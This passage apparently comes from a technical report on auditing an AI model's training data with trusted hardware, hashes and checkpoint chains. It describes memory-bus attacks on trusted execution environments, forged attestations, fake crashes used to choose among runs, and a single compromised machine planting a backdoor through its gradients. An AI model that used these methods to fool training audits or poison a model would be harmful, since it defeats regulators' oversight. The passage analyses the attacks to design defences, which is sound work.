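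Random changes are harder to handle. Many image loaders crop or flip each picture differently in every epoch (called augmentation), so there is no fixed result to hash in advance. The loader can instead check the original and derive its random choices from a recorded seed, for example as

choice = H(seed ‖ epoch ‖ i),

where i is the record's position. With the same software, an auditor can then recreate any version of any picture. If something goes wrong in 1% of the versions, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include at least one of them.

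### Attacks on protected memory

Copying a record into protected memory, hashing the copy and training on it is safe only if the copy does not change after it is hashed. On current servers, someone who can open the machine may be able to change it.

Early trusted execution environments on PCs protected a small amount of memory against both tampering and replay. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, server processors gave up these protections when the limit on encrypted memory rose from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A server's processor can still tell that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. Researchers have exploited such weaknesses several times:

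- BadRAM, from late 2024, broke AMD's protections with $10 worth of equipment, as SecurityWeek reported.
- Battering RAM, from 2025, used a $50 device between the processor and the memory. It could corrupt protected memory or replay old contents on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to The Hacker News (2025).
- TEE.fail, also from 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys behind Intel's attestation from servers with newer DDR5 memory.
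- DDRop, from September 2026, makes some writes to DDR5 memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built the device from $159 worth of parts. It takes one brief visit to install, and the attacker also has to control the host's software.

DDRop suggests how a record could change after it is checked. Suppose the loader copies record 7 into memory that previously held record 6. The processor hashes the new copy while it is still in the processor's cache, and the hash matches. If the write to main memory was lost, the program gets record 6 when it reads that memory again later. De Meulemeester and colleagues didn't attack a training program, and hitting one particular record might be difficult.

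A dishonest trainer could more easily forge the attestation. With the extracted Intel keys, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for software that ran without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting evidence from a GPU in another computer. PAL\*M relies on both kinds of attestation and excludes physical attacks from its security model. A trainer with such a key could sign a statement naming the approved dataset without reading the data.

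Intel's TDX has a stronger memory-protection mode that prevents a DDRop attacker from tampering with other people's virtual machines. This helps customers more than regulators, because the attacker can still change the measurement of a virtual machine they started themselves, which is all a dishonest trainer needs to do.

AMD and Intel both consider these physical attacks out of scope. AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel has not changed its earlier position (*TEE.fail*, 2025). Both companies released software fixes after BadRAM, but Battering RAM bypassed those fixes, according to KU Leuven, the university where some of the researchers work. Chuang and colleagues say Intel can't fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update.

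For now, the best defence is to find out where the machine is and who looks after it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a system in which the organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each of its processors. The verifier checks that the processor's unique identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation evidence, so an attacker can't pass off their own machine as one in a guarded data centre. AMD has a similar scheme for cloud providers, and Intel has one for any owner of its processors.

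This assumes that the organisation keeps attackers away from its own machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians and tampering during delivery as ways attackers could still reach them. If the trainer owns the data centre, its certificate gives a regulator no assurance, and the regulator would need an independent company to run or guard the machines.

Guards don't stop software-only attacks. *Mior* (2026) presents an attack that lets a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines, or forge their attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses software to extract the secret from which an older AMD server processor derives its attestation key.

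Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties can run the same step on hardware from several makers and decide later which attestation to trust. A regulator could require all the attestations to agree. This would work well for hashing or tokenising a dataset, which gives identical results on any hardware. Training a model twice would double the cost, and rounding differences would make the two models differ slightly. Using several machines would also give an attacker who wants to steal the data more targets.

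### Many machines and restarts

Suppose 2,000 machines share a ten-day run on a trillion tokens. If each one fails once every three years on average, the run will have almost two failures a day, or about 18 in total. After a failure, the machines typically return to the last checkpoint and repeat the work since then. With hourly checkpoints, each failure would repeat half an hour of work on average, so the machines would reread about nine hours' worth of data.

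This produces a wrong total in a multiset hash that counts every read. In the earlier example, records A, B and C had the hashes 7, 12 and 30, and the correct total modulo 101 was 96. Suppose the program saves a checkpoint after A, reads B and crashes, then restarts from the checkpoint and reads B and C. B is counted twice, so the product of the four hashes modulo 101 is 41.

Saving the running total with the checkpoint fixes this. The program then restarts from 7, multiplies by 12 and 30, and gets 96. That is also the correct total for the finished model, because the crash erased whatever the model had learned from its first reading of B.

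The total has to stay attached to the right weights. Otherwise, a trainer could train on the unlicensed book X and pair the resulting weights with a total from a clean checkpoint. To prevent this, the machines can hash everything in checkpoint k together:

sₖ = H(weights ‖ optimiser state ‖ reading positions ‖ totals).

They then sign a statement containing both sₖ₋₁ and sₖ for each hour of training. The verifier checks that each hour starts from the state in which the previous one ended.

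This chain leaves out abandoned attempts. A trainer can fake a crash, resume from the same checkpoint with a different reading order, and keep whichever model it prefers. If the machines had to publish each statement immediately in an append-only log, an outsider could at least see how often the run returned to an earlier checkpoint.

When a machine fails permanently, others take over its share of the data. They may read one part twice and skip another. Checking each record against a Merkle tree won't reveal this because all the records are genuine, but the product of all the machines' totals will be wrong.

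The number of statements is manageable. If every machine signs one each hour, the verifier receives 480,000 in ten days. Sakurai's measurements imply that checking an Intel attestation takes about 14 milliseconds and checking who manages the machine takes another 5, so checking all the statements one after another would take about 2.6 hours.

A bigger problem is that one bad machine may be enough to plant a backdoor, because its gradients affect the whole model. Each machine's share is 500 million tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly's group contained only about 420,000. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising any given machine, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one out of 2,000 is

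1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

If that attacker can also forge attestations, the bad machine's statements will look like those from the other machines. Those machines could repeat a random sample of the bad machine's work and compare the gradients, but a small sample would probably miss a few false steps, as with the replays described earlier.
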